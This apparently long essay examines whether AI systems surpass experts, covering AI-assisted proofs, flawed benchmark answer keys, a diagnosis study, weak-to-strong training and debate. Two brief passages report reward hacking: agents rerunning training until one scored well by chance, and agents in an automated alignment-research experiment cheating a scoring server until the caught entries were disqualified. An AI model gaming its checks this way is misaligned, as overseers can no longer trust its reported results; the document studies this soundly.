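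Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the work is at least a fixed multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which is compatible with ω = 2. Many specialists thought ω was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in this, though he saw no strong argument either way. He had expected proving that ω is above 2 to be nearly as hard as solving the most famous open problem in his field.

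A model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have answered 2, just as the imitators in the chess example repeated a mistake that most of their experts shared. Agreeing with experts doesn't help a proof pass checking. Another example is Erdős's question of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart in a line gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives slightly more, and for decades most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could give significantly more than that. OpenAI reports that its model found arrangements that do, for infinitely many values of n.

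### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected their distribution to the zeta function and conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If they do, the count of primes up to any number stays very close to its predicted value.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude, drawing on decades of their research, raised this to 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

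The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting a tenfold zero as ten, so a polynomial of degree 1,000 can have tenfold zeros at no more than 100 points. Stepanov used this fact to limit the number of solutions to certain equations. The method was hard to adapt because repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, a known way of carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another.

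Alpöge and Claude achieved this together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude's suggestion came late in the argument. Nobody knows whether Claude would have succeeded without a number theorist directing it.

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly the vetted statement. Several independently written checkers accepted the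 proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

Using several checkers is safer than relying on one, which might have a flaw. A machine that searches for whatever a checker accepts might find the flaw instead of a proof, much as the agents in Epoch AI's experiment repeated training runs until one scored well by chance. A second checker, written by different people in a different programming language, would probably reject a false proof that exploited a flaw in the first.

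None of these checks shows why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and a version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long.

### Other results and the human work behind them

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, as the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s and specialists expected. The conjecture compares two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large matrix efficiently, using a trick that depends on the minus signs. Valiant conjectured that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports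 that Anthropic's proof gives a slightly stronger minimum for the number of operations than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's model had also settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Scientific American, the model proved that the equations sometimes "blow up", meaning that they predict infinite speed at some point, and the proof-checking program Lean certified the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations in 2013 to look for this behaviour in a simpler set of equations. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

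A reader who doesn't know the earlier work behind a proof may give the model too much credit. The computer scientist Yuen could judge another OpenAI proof well because it began where one of his own papers had stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the proof got further by using techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew collectively. This resembles how Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, except that a checker could confirm the proof without a clinical trial.

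The results on matrices, prime numbers and fluids are stronger examples of AI surpassing experts than the laboratory findings about phages, leukaemia drugs and repeating DNA. The mathematical answers were missing from the record, generations of specialists had looked for them, and the proofs are correct. Earlier work contained parts of the answers, but nobody has found an earlier complete solution.

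### Answering questions and asking them

People had posed all of these problems. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, objected that language models are like excellent students, who answer the questions they are given. Great scientists, he argued, ask questions that nobody else has thought of, often because they doubt something that everyone else accepts.

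The results of 2026 answer part of this objection. A model that only repeated what textbooks expect would not have concluded that ω is 9/4, so training on the literature did not stop models from contradicting it, at least in mathematics. But however many problems models solve, the objection that they don't choose the questions still stands, since Wolf never denied that they could become very good at solving them.

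The distinction is less clear inside a long proof. To prove that ω is 9/4, a model must first conjecture that value. The library for the Riemann hypothesis contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, most of which nobody had asked about. The model that worked on matrices also needed new concepts, such as the "sphere tensors" in its lower bound. Pass generalised a lemma from the model's October proof into a framework of his own.

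These ideas are evidence that models can propose useful tools, but they fall short of what Wolf asked for, because they helped answer a question that people already cared about. Claude's work on the zeros of zeta came a little closer, since nobody had requested the result. Mathematicians had been raising that percentage for decades, though, so the question wasn't new either.

Posing an interesting question is also much harder to reward than proving a theorem. A program can generate endless true statements that Lean will verify, but almost all of them are as dull as the sum of two particular large numbers. Mathematicians judge a conjecture by what it explains and what other work it leads to, which may take years to become clear. One test would be to publish conjectures by models and mathematicians without identifying their source, then compare how many of each attracted work from other people.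 Until someone does this, it will remain an open question whether models have the limitation Wolf describes.

### When the check is an experiment

The success carries over most directly to work that derives consequences from accepted rules. The matrix result is as much computer science as mathematics, and theoretical physicists spend much of their time calculating what known equations imply. A system good at proofs should help with such work even if nobody translates it into Lean.

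The derivation can't show that the equations describe the world. No real fluid reaches infinite speed, so the Navier–Stokes proof reveals a fault in the equations as a description of fluids. Physicists need observations to find out what real fluids do instead.

Biology and chemistry depend even more on facts that cannot be derived from axioms, such as whether KIRA6 kills a particular leukaemia cell. Reinforcement learning could use the results of laboratory tests as its reward, but each test would take days or weeks. By comparison, 凤凰网 reports that the results OpenAI selected took an average of about three hours of computing each.

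Long arguments are also harder to build from experimental findings, because the findings always carry some chance of error. If each step in a chain of reasoning has a 99.9% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no mistake. A lemma verified in Lean is as reliable as the axioms, so a proof can rest on hundreds of thousands of such lemmas. A machine that reasons about cells can't simply build on its intermediate conclusions in this way. It has to check them along the way with experiments that can also be wrong.

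## Scoring AI against answers written by experts

In many tests of scientific ability, experts write both the questions and the answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. The score therefore measures agreement with those experts, and the model loses a point when its answer is right and theirs is wrong. By contrast, the proof checker Lean can confirm a proof that no mathematician expected, and an experiment can confirm a forecast that surprised everyone, without relying on an expert's answer.

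If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, someone who knew the true answer to every question would score 90%. Suppose an expert who trained in the same field as the people who wrote the key gets 95% of the questions right where the key is correct, and makes the same mistake as the key on half of the others. The expert would score 0.95 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 90.5%.

| Out of 100 questions | Matches on the 90 sound answers | Matches on the 10 wrong answers | Score | Truly right |
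|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answerer | 90 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Expert | 85.5 | 5 | 90.5 | 90.5 at most |

The expert scores slightly higher than the perfect answerer, despite being wrong on at least 9.5 questions that the perfect answerer got right. Errors in the key don't matter much when one model scores 40% and another 60%, but they do near the top of the scale, where people start comparing models with experts. With this key, a score of 97% would be a bad sign, because a model could reach it only by matching wrong answers, perhaps after memorising the key.

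An expert can sometimes start from an answer and write a question that no expert could solve, as in Yudkowsky's example of the two large primes. Few scientific questions can be written this way. Usually the author has to solve the problem, so the answer key is only as reliable as the author's solution.

Some test makers have measured how well other experts agree with the answer key. For *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2024) collected 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and had people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answer them. These experts scored 65%, or 74% after leaving out answers they later recognised as clear mistakes. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-4 scored 39%. Later models outscored both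 groups. The 65% is a useful baseline, but the experts were answering questions written by someone else, often outside their own narrow speciality.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Once models do well on a test, its makers look for questions that models still fail. This filter removes a much larger share of the sound questions than of the flawed ones. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong answers in the key, and models solve 80% of the other 970. The filter leaves 194 of the sound questions. It also leaves all 30 flawed ones, if no model happens to give the wrong answer in the key. The share of flawed questions rises from 3% to 13%.

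| Share of sound questions that models solve | Sound questions left | Flawed questions left | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 970 | 30 | 3% |
| 80% | 194 | 30 | 13% |
| 95% | about 49 | 30 | 38% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | 76% |

The same thing happens to an old test even if no one filters it. As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

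### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test built with such a filter is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the exam's 2,500 public questions. About 41% are on mathematics, and the rest range from chemistry to classics. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

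Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees then refined and narrowed down. If 3% of those attempts had a wrong answer in the key and no model matched it, 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%, would have been flawed before the review. (This is only a rough guide, because contributors could revise a question and try again.)

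The review of questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* was not designed to catch every error, since reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers later had students from leading American universities work through two samples of 200 questions. After the first sample, the organisers removed or revised questions with problems similar to those the students had found. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the final key.

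The answer keys appear less reliable in biology and chemistry. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, published a 2025 audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI report a disagreement rate of about 18% for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. Much of the difference comes from how disagreements are counted. Their figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. They prefer to use several reviewers because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that supported the answer key.

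They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. That is a fair defence, but if nobody else can check an answer, a model that disagrees with it may be wrong, or may have found a mistake by the only person who has done the experiment.

In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. Scores were low partly because of the filter, since o1 was one of the models the contributors had to defeat. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If all the disputed answers are wrong, a perfect answerer would score about 85%, so scores can't rise much further.

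Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that a model that can search may come across the answers, because search engines have indexed copies of the test and papers discussing it. The questions have also been public for nearly two years and may have entered training data. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect this. Leaked answers probably don't explain most of the rise, because models of the same generation also do well on unpublished problems.

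Several groups have since tried to fix the test. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised it systematically in *HLE-Verified*, and models' scores rose substantially. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI announced plans for HLE-Rolling, a version to be updated regularly with corrections and new questions, and have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. This does not show a decline from 74.2%, because the model and the questions are both different. The change in questions could have moved scores either way, since removing flawed questions raises scores and removing easy ones lowers them.

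Even with a cleaner answer key, the exam wouldn't show whether a model is better than people. The published results cover only models, and it is hard to say which people to compare them with. No single person knows both hummingbird anatomy and the inscriptions on Roman tombstones, so any individual would do terribly on the whole exam, and a model could easily beat that score. The contributors as a group would do almost perfectly because they wrote the key, so no model could beat them.

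### Physicists check the failures

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined why graders marked models' answers wrong. Faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, reviewed questions in their own subfields from six physics tests. They classified each apparent failure as a model error, a correct answer that the grader had rejected, or a defect in the question or its answer key.

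Graders made some simple mistakes. In one problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth ball of the same weight P rests on top. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), and the answer key gave √6P/18. These are equal, about 0.136P, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Defective questions often left out a necessary convention. One asked for the energy of a magnetic system without making clear how to write down the magnetic moments, and two standard ways give energies that differ by a factor of four.

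On the physics part of HLE, the experts examined 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the question or answer key in 86 cases, the grader in four and the model in eight. Removing those 86 questions raised the model's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

That rise may be inflated because the experts looked only at the model's failures. They could find points it had unfairly lost, but not points it had gained by matching a wrong answer in the key. Dropping 86 failed questions from a set of 202 would by itself raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%. The experts also saw the model's answers, which may have made some of those answers seem more convincing.

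Their work on CMT-Benchmark, a test of the theory of solids and liquids, avoids the one-sidedness because they reviewed all 50 questions, whether the model had passed or failed them. They repaired 29, dropped one, and kept the same grading method. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, so the old answer keys had greatly understated what the model could do.

The remaining failures were real mistakes by the model. In one HLE problem, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but on all four attempts it reported the sum of their reciprocals instead of the sum of the numbers. In another, it used a rule about the centre of mass to work out where the pieces of an exploding projectile land, although the rule doesn't apply if the pieces land at different times.

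### Fifty unpublished calculations

A test can avoid leaked answers by using problems whose solutions nobody has published. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists across theoretical physics for research problems with definite, hard-to-guess answers, and received 50. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, while physicists in neighbouring specialities would need much longer.

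Many contributors adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers. One paper, for example, calculated the Page time, a quantity related to how information gets out of a black hole, in five dimensions. The new problem was to find the Page time for a similar arrangement in four dimensions. An author of the paper needed about a day to change the equations and solve them again by computer. Two of the weaker AI agents found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which gives the wrong answer.

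Chandra and colleagues ran five agents without human hints, once with web search and once without. They asked for numerical answers to avoid arguments over whether two formulas are equivalent.

| Agent's model | Correct with web search (out of 50) | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
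| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web search cost $116, a little over $2 per problem. Each agent ran only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems could be luck. Chandra and colleagues also can't completely rule out leakage, because some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions.

Astra's score was lower at first because its answers differed from the answer key on several other problems. The researchers went back to the specialists who had written those problems. In every case, the specialist's solution contained a subtle error, and the corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

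In the one problem that Astra failed, it had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The contributor had started with the equation and generated the curve, which is like multiplying primes and then asking someone else for the factors. No other agent solved the problem, and nobody knows whether another physicist could. Astra's failure doesn't show that an expert outperformed it, because the contributor never had to find the equation from the curve.

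### How to settle a dispute with the key

A disagreement between a model and an expert should not be settled by reputation. In theoretical physics, both can show their working, and a third person can look for the first line where the two derivations differ.

Suppose the answer key gives the acceleration of a block sliding down a rough slope as g(sin θ + μ cos θ), while a model's answer has a minus sign instead of the plus. The acceleration of free fall is g, the angle of the slope is θ, and μ measures the friction. The key is wrong, whoever wrote it, because it implies that more friction would make the block speed up faster. Research calculations are much longer, but physicists check them in similar ways. They look at special cases with known answers, make sure the units agree, and recalculate the result with a separate program.

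Ideally, another specialist who hasn't seen either answer would solve the problem. An expert who knows which number the model got may stop looking for mistakes as soon as the corrected solution produces it. It would also be worth rechecking some problems on which the model and the key agree. Two separate calculations are unlikely to reach the same long decimal by accident, but they can both rely on the same faulty formula from the literature.

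Checking the working is enough only when the answer follows from agreed equations. To settle a dispute about the hummingbird's tendons, someone has to dissect a hummingbird. In CASP16, the microscope's density maps were needed to show that some predicted protein structures were better than the experimenters' own models. In medicine, the deciding evidence may be a biopsy.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

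In 2025, Microsoft tested its diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it diagnosed up to 85% of them correctly, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the 21 doctors, all generalists, got 19.9% right but were at a large disadvantage because the researchers had barred them from using search engines or textbooks and from consulting colleagues.

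All 304 cases came from a journal that publishes unusual ones, so a system that always suggests a rare disease would do better on them than in an ordinary clinic.

The ground truth for a journal case is the diagnosis in the published report. The patient's doctors reached it with far more time and information than anyone has in a simulation, and often confirmed it with a biopsy, a culture or a genetic test. This makes it a better standard than a panel's opinion, the only standard the judges of MYCIN's prescriptions had.

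Scoring answers against published diagnoses also limits the study to cases that doctors had already solved. MAI-DxO might be able to diagnose patients whom no specialist can, but this method wouldn't show it.

The choice of physicians is a bigger problem. A generalist who sees a very strange case is supposed to recognise that it is strange and refer the patient to someone who knows more. Imagine ten specialists who each diagnose 90% of the cases in their own field and 20% of the cases in other fields. If the cases are spread evenly over the ten fields, each specialist gets 27% right overall. A system that gets 85% right would beat each of them, but a hospital that sent each patient to the right specialist would get 90%.

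That comparison slightly favors the hospital, because choosing the right specialist can be a large part of diagnosing a puzzling illness, and real patients sometimes spend years with the wrong one. A fair test would let a generalist refer the simulated patient to specialists and score the whole team's answer. The researchers could also record how often the first referral was wrong, because a system that only improved referrals might help patients a great deal.

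### Better than which experts?

These tests involve quite different groups of people, and much of the confusion about "beating experts" comes from treating those groups as the same.

| Test | Human comparison | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Experts in the same field as the question | Later models beat the experts recruited |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None | Models match most of the key |
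| TheoPhysEval | The specialist who set each problem | A model made fewer errors than the specialists on their own problems |
| Microsoft's diagnosis study | Generalist physicians, without textbooks or colleagues | The system beat the generalists recruited |

Only TheoPhysEval gives real evidence of performance above the best experts. Each contributor chose their own problem and had often written the paper behind it, so they were close to the best person in the world to answer it. Several contributors still made mistakes that Astra did not, and Astra failed only on the problem that its author had built backwards. This comes close to Cunningham's super-strong standard, in which the system is compared with the best person on each question.

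This evidence is weaker than a planned contest would provide. Contributors were helping with a test, and may have checked their solutions less carefully than they would for publication. Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of errors, and no other specialists tried the problems. In a proper contest, two or three specialists would solve each problem separately, with a reward for accuracy, before anyone compared their answers with the model's. I expect the specialists would make fewer mistakes under those conditions, but they would probably need more than two hours and would certainly cost more than $2.

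The result also covers only one part of physics. All 50 problems could be solved by extending known methods, and someone had already turned each into a precise calculation. Chandra and colleagues found that current agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is still interesting. Ansari and colleagues used agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and could not fully solve any of them. An answer key written by experts can't measure success on open problems, because no expert has the answers.

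## Checking answers that experts cannot judge directly

Some answers are too new or too long for any expert to judge by reading them, so people need checks that depend less on an expert's opinion. A computer can verify a formal proof, a laboratory can run a blind experiment, and later results can show whether a forecast was right. Engineers and doctors can see whether a device or drug works. Experts can also use AI to help them judge.

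| Check | Cost | Delay | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Computing time, and an expert to vet the statement | Hours to days once the proof is in Lean | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Blind experiment | Staff, equipment and materials for every test | Days to months | A lucky result, or an effect that occurs only in that laboratory's conditions |
| Dated forecasts | Little per forecast, but hundreds of questions | Until the results arrive, often months or years | A right answer reached for the wrong reason |
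| A device or drug that works | Usually the highest, especially for drugs | Months for some devices, years for most drugs | A false theory of why it works, or a rare harm |
| Expert judgement with AI help | Hours of expert time | Hours to weeks | A persuasive mistake, or one that the expert and the AI share |

A proof checker will accept any claim about the whole numbers that are both above 5 and below 3, because no such numbers exist. A long list of assumptions can contain a similar contradiction that is hard to notice. Practical success can also mislead. People once drained marshes to get rid of the "bad air" that they blamed for malaria, and the disease declined because the mosquitoes that spread it breed in marshes. Anyone who trusted the bad-air theory as a result would have gone on to try to prevent malaria by removing smells.

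In a blind experiment, the people taking the measurements don't know which samples came from the machine's proposals, so their hopes can't bias the results. The results could still be due to luck or a contaminated batch of cells.

### How many forecasts are enough

Forecasts are cheap to collect, but a fair comparison takes more questions than people might expect. Suppose a model is right about 66% of experiments and the best experts about 60%. If each side answers n independent questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores, which measures how much it varies by luck, is

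√(0.66 × 0.34/n + 0.60 × 0.40/n) = √(0.4644/n).

Researchers usually want a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which luck alone would produce only 5% of the time if the two sides were equally good. Setting 0.06 equal to 1.96 × √(0.4644/n) gives

n = 0.4644 × (1.96/0.06)² ≈ 496,

or about 500 questions for each side. If the model were right 80% of the time, about 40 would do. If it were right 62% of the time, the number would be about 4,600.

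Even with 500 questions, a study would miss a true six-point lead about half the time, because the measured lead will fall below six points that often. Raising the chance of finding it to 80% takes about 1,000 questions.

Giving the model and the experts the same questions reduces the number needed only if they tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the model alone is right on 13% of the questions, the experts alone are right on 7%, and both are right or both wrong on the rest. About 210 shared questions are then enough. On BrainBench, however, the questions that were hard for neuroscientists mostly differed from those that were hard for models, so sharing questions would not reduce the number needed by much.

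The questions also have to be independent. Ten outcomes of one drug trial don't count as ten questions, because a drug that fails on one outcome will often fail on the others. A narrow speciality may take years to produce 500 separate results, and by then developers will have replaced the model.

### Slow and noisy feedback in biology

Laboratory tests of a model's ideas have a similar problem. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues describe the feedback in biomedicine as "sparse, delayed, and noisy", and say each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. But in mathematics, checking costs almost nothing, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the few that pass.

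Noise makes this strategy much less effective. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and a laboratory test confirms 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The test will confirm 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones, so fewer than half of the apparent discoveries are real. Repeating the test on all 88 would leave 32 true hypotheses and two or three false ones, but it would take another round of experiments and lose eight more true hypotheses. This calculation also assumes that the two tests fail independently, which they won't if both use the same faulty cells.

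An accurate test can also provide little evidence about the question that matters. Binimetinib killed leukaemia cells in a dish at very low concentrations but had done little for patients in an earlier trial.

Fang and colleagues propose that AI continually review hypotheses as results accumulate, while scientists choose which experiments to run. The AI would also record which hypothesis led to each result. This record would make failures easier to count, provided that nobody could leave any out.

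### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied whether a model trained on people's poor judgements can surpass the people who made them. They used a small model in place of the people.

They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, making mistakes as it went, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that the large model could be expected to do. Their main measure is

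recovered share of the gap = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the recovered share is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. The share is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, and negative if it does worse.

| Task | Recovered share with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
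| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size | Training through a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the task's text without labels |

The student beat its teacher in nearly every setting. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model had already learned much of what it needed in pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which ability to use. The teacher's mistakes also seem to have been hard to learn. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did, although training rewarded every student for copying them.

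The ceiling argument still applies if training goes on long enough. With unlimited labels, a student that fitted them perfectly would reproduce every one of the teacher's mistakes, and the recovered share would be 0. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training examples, which is a sign of this effect. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by about 0.15, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

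Rewarding confidence reduces the copying because the student can keep an answer that its teacher marked wrong. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical recovered share on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But the student may be confident and wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns of this risk where the teacher has blind spots, since the teacher can't correct mistakes it doesn't detect.

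Burns and colleagues point out two ways these experiments differ from the scientific case. First, the student had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the ability it recovered was mostly human. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit. Second, language models have learned a lot about how people think, so human mistakes may be easier for them to copy than the mistakes of a small model.

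### Later results with weak teachers and none

A teacher does worse on unfamiliar material, and its student may too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than the teacher. The researchers compare the teacher to a radiologist who misreads scans from a different machine. Their remedy uses several teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, without access to the correct labels.

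In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained a model without a teacher. They had the model label a set of examples so that each label was easy to predict from the rest and no two contradicted each other, then trained it on those labels. One task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people averaged 60% accuracy, while the model reached 80%, as high as when it was trained on the correct answers.

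The method can only bring out an idea that the model already connects with the task. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the model did no better than guessing.

A more serious problem is that the model may settle on a consistent idea that isn't the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind, along with methods that train a model on easy questions and then apply it to hard ones. In one test, they added a note saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. In others, nearly all the training examples were correct, or some questions had no factual answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. In science, what most experts believe is also a consistent idea, and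 a model has seen far more evidence of it than of the truth about an open question. A model that labelled its own examples by what experts believe would very rarely contradict itself, but it would be wrong wherever the experts are.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that AI agents found methods with a much higher recovered share. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached a share of 0.23 on a task of choosing the better chatbot reply. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

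Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score, which would not be possible on an open question. The agents never saw the answers, but they could keep whatever scored well. Some cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it caught.

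Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

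These experiments show that a model trained on flawed labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves. But in all of them, the researchers could tell which students had surpassed their teachers because they had the correct answers. A scientist with an open question has no correct answer to compare with the student's, and has to find another way to check it.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

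It is often easier to confirm a flaw that someone has pointed out than to find it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues used this idea to propose debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. They hoped a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent can direct the judge to its weakest step.

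In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 judges who were not experts in the subjects. Each judge read two statements about a little-known development, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and chose the one that seemed true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each defended one statement in three short turns, and the judge chose again. In other sessions, a single adviser argued for one statement, which might be the false one, and the judge could ask the adviser questions.

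| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement for individual judges was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not a high score when there are only two options. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and 92 people flipping coins could plausibly score as well. The judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had ensured that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the subject. Making those judges doubt their belief would have been enough to raise the score. The judges with a single adviser started with fewer wrong answers, so they had less room to improve.

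Combining judges' separate votes gave the highest score in the study, whereas groups that discussed a debate afterwards stayed about as accurate as before. Confident judges were also right more often. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the pool.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. A copy that was right but outvoted gave up its answer 26% of the time, while one that was wrong and outvoted adopted the right answer 18% of the time. Mixing different models reversed this pattern, although for panels of three the change could be due to chance.

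Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates the successes from the failures. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic of the same strength says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. (The score averages how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.)

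In one successful pair, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. So criticism can help a judge assess work that it mostly couldn't do itself. But debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

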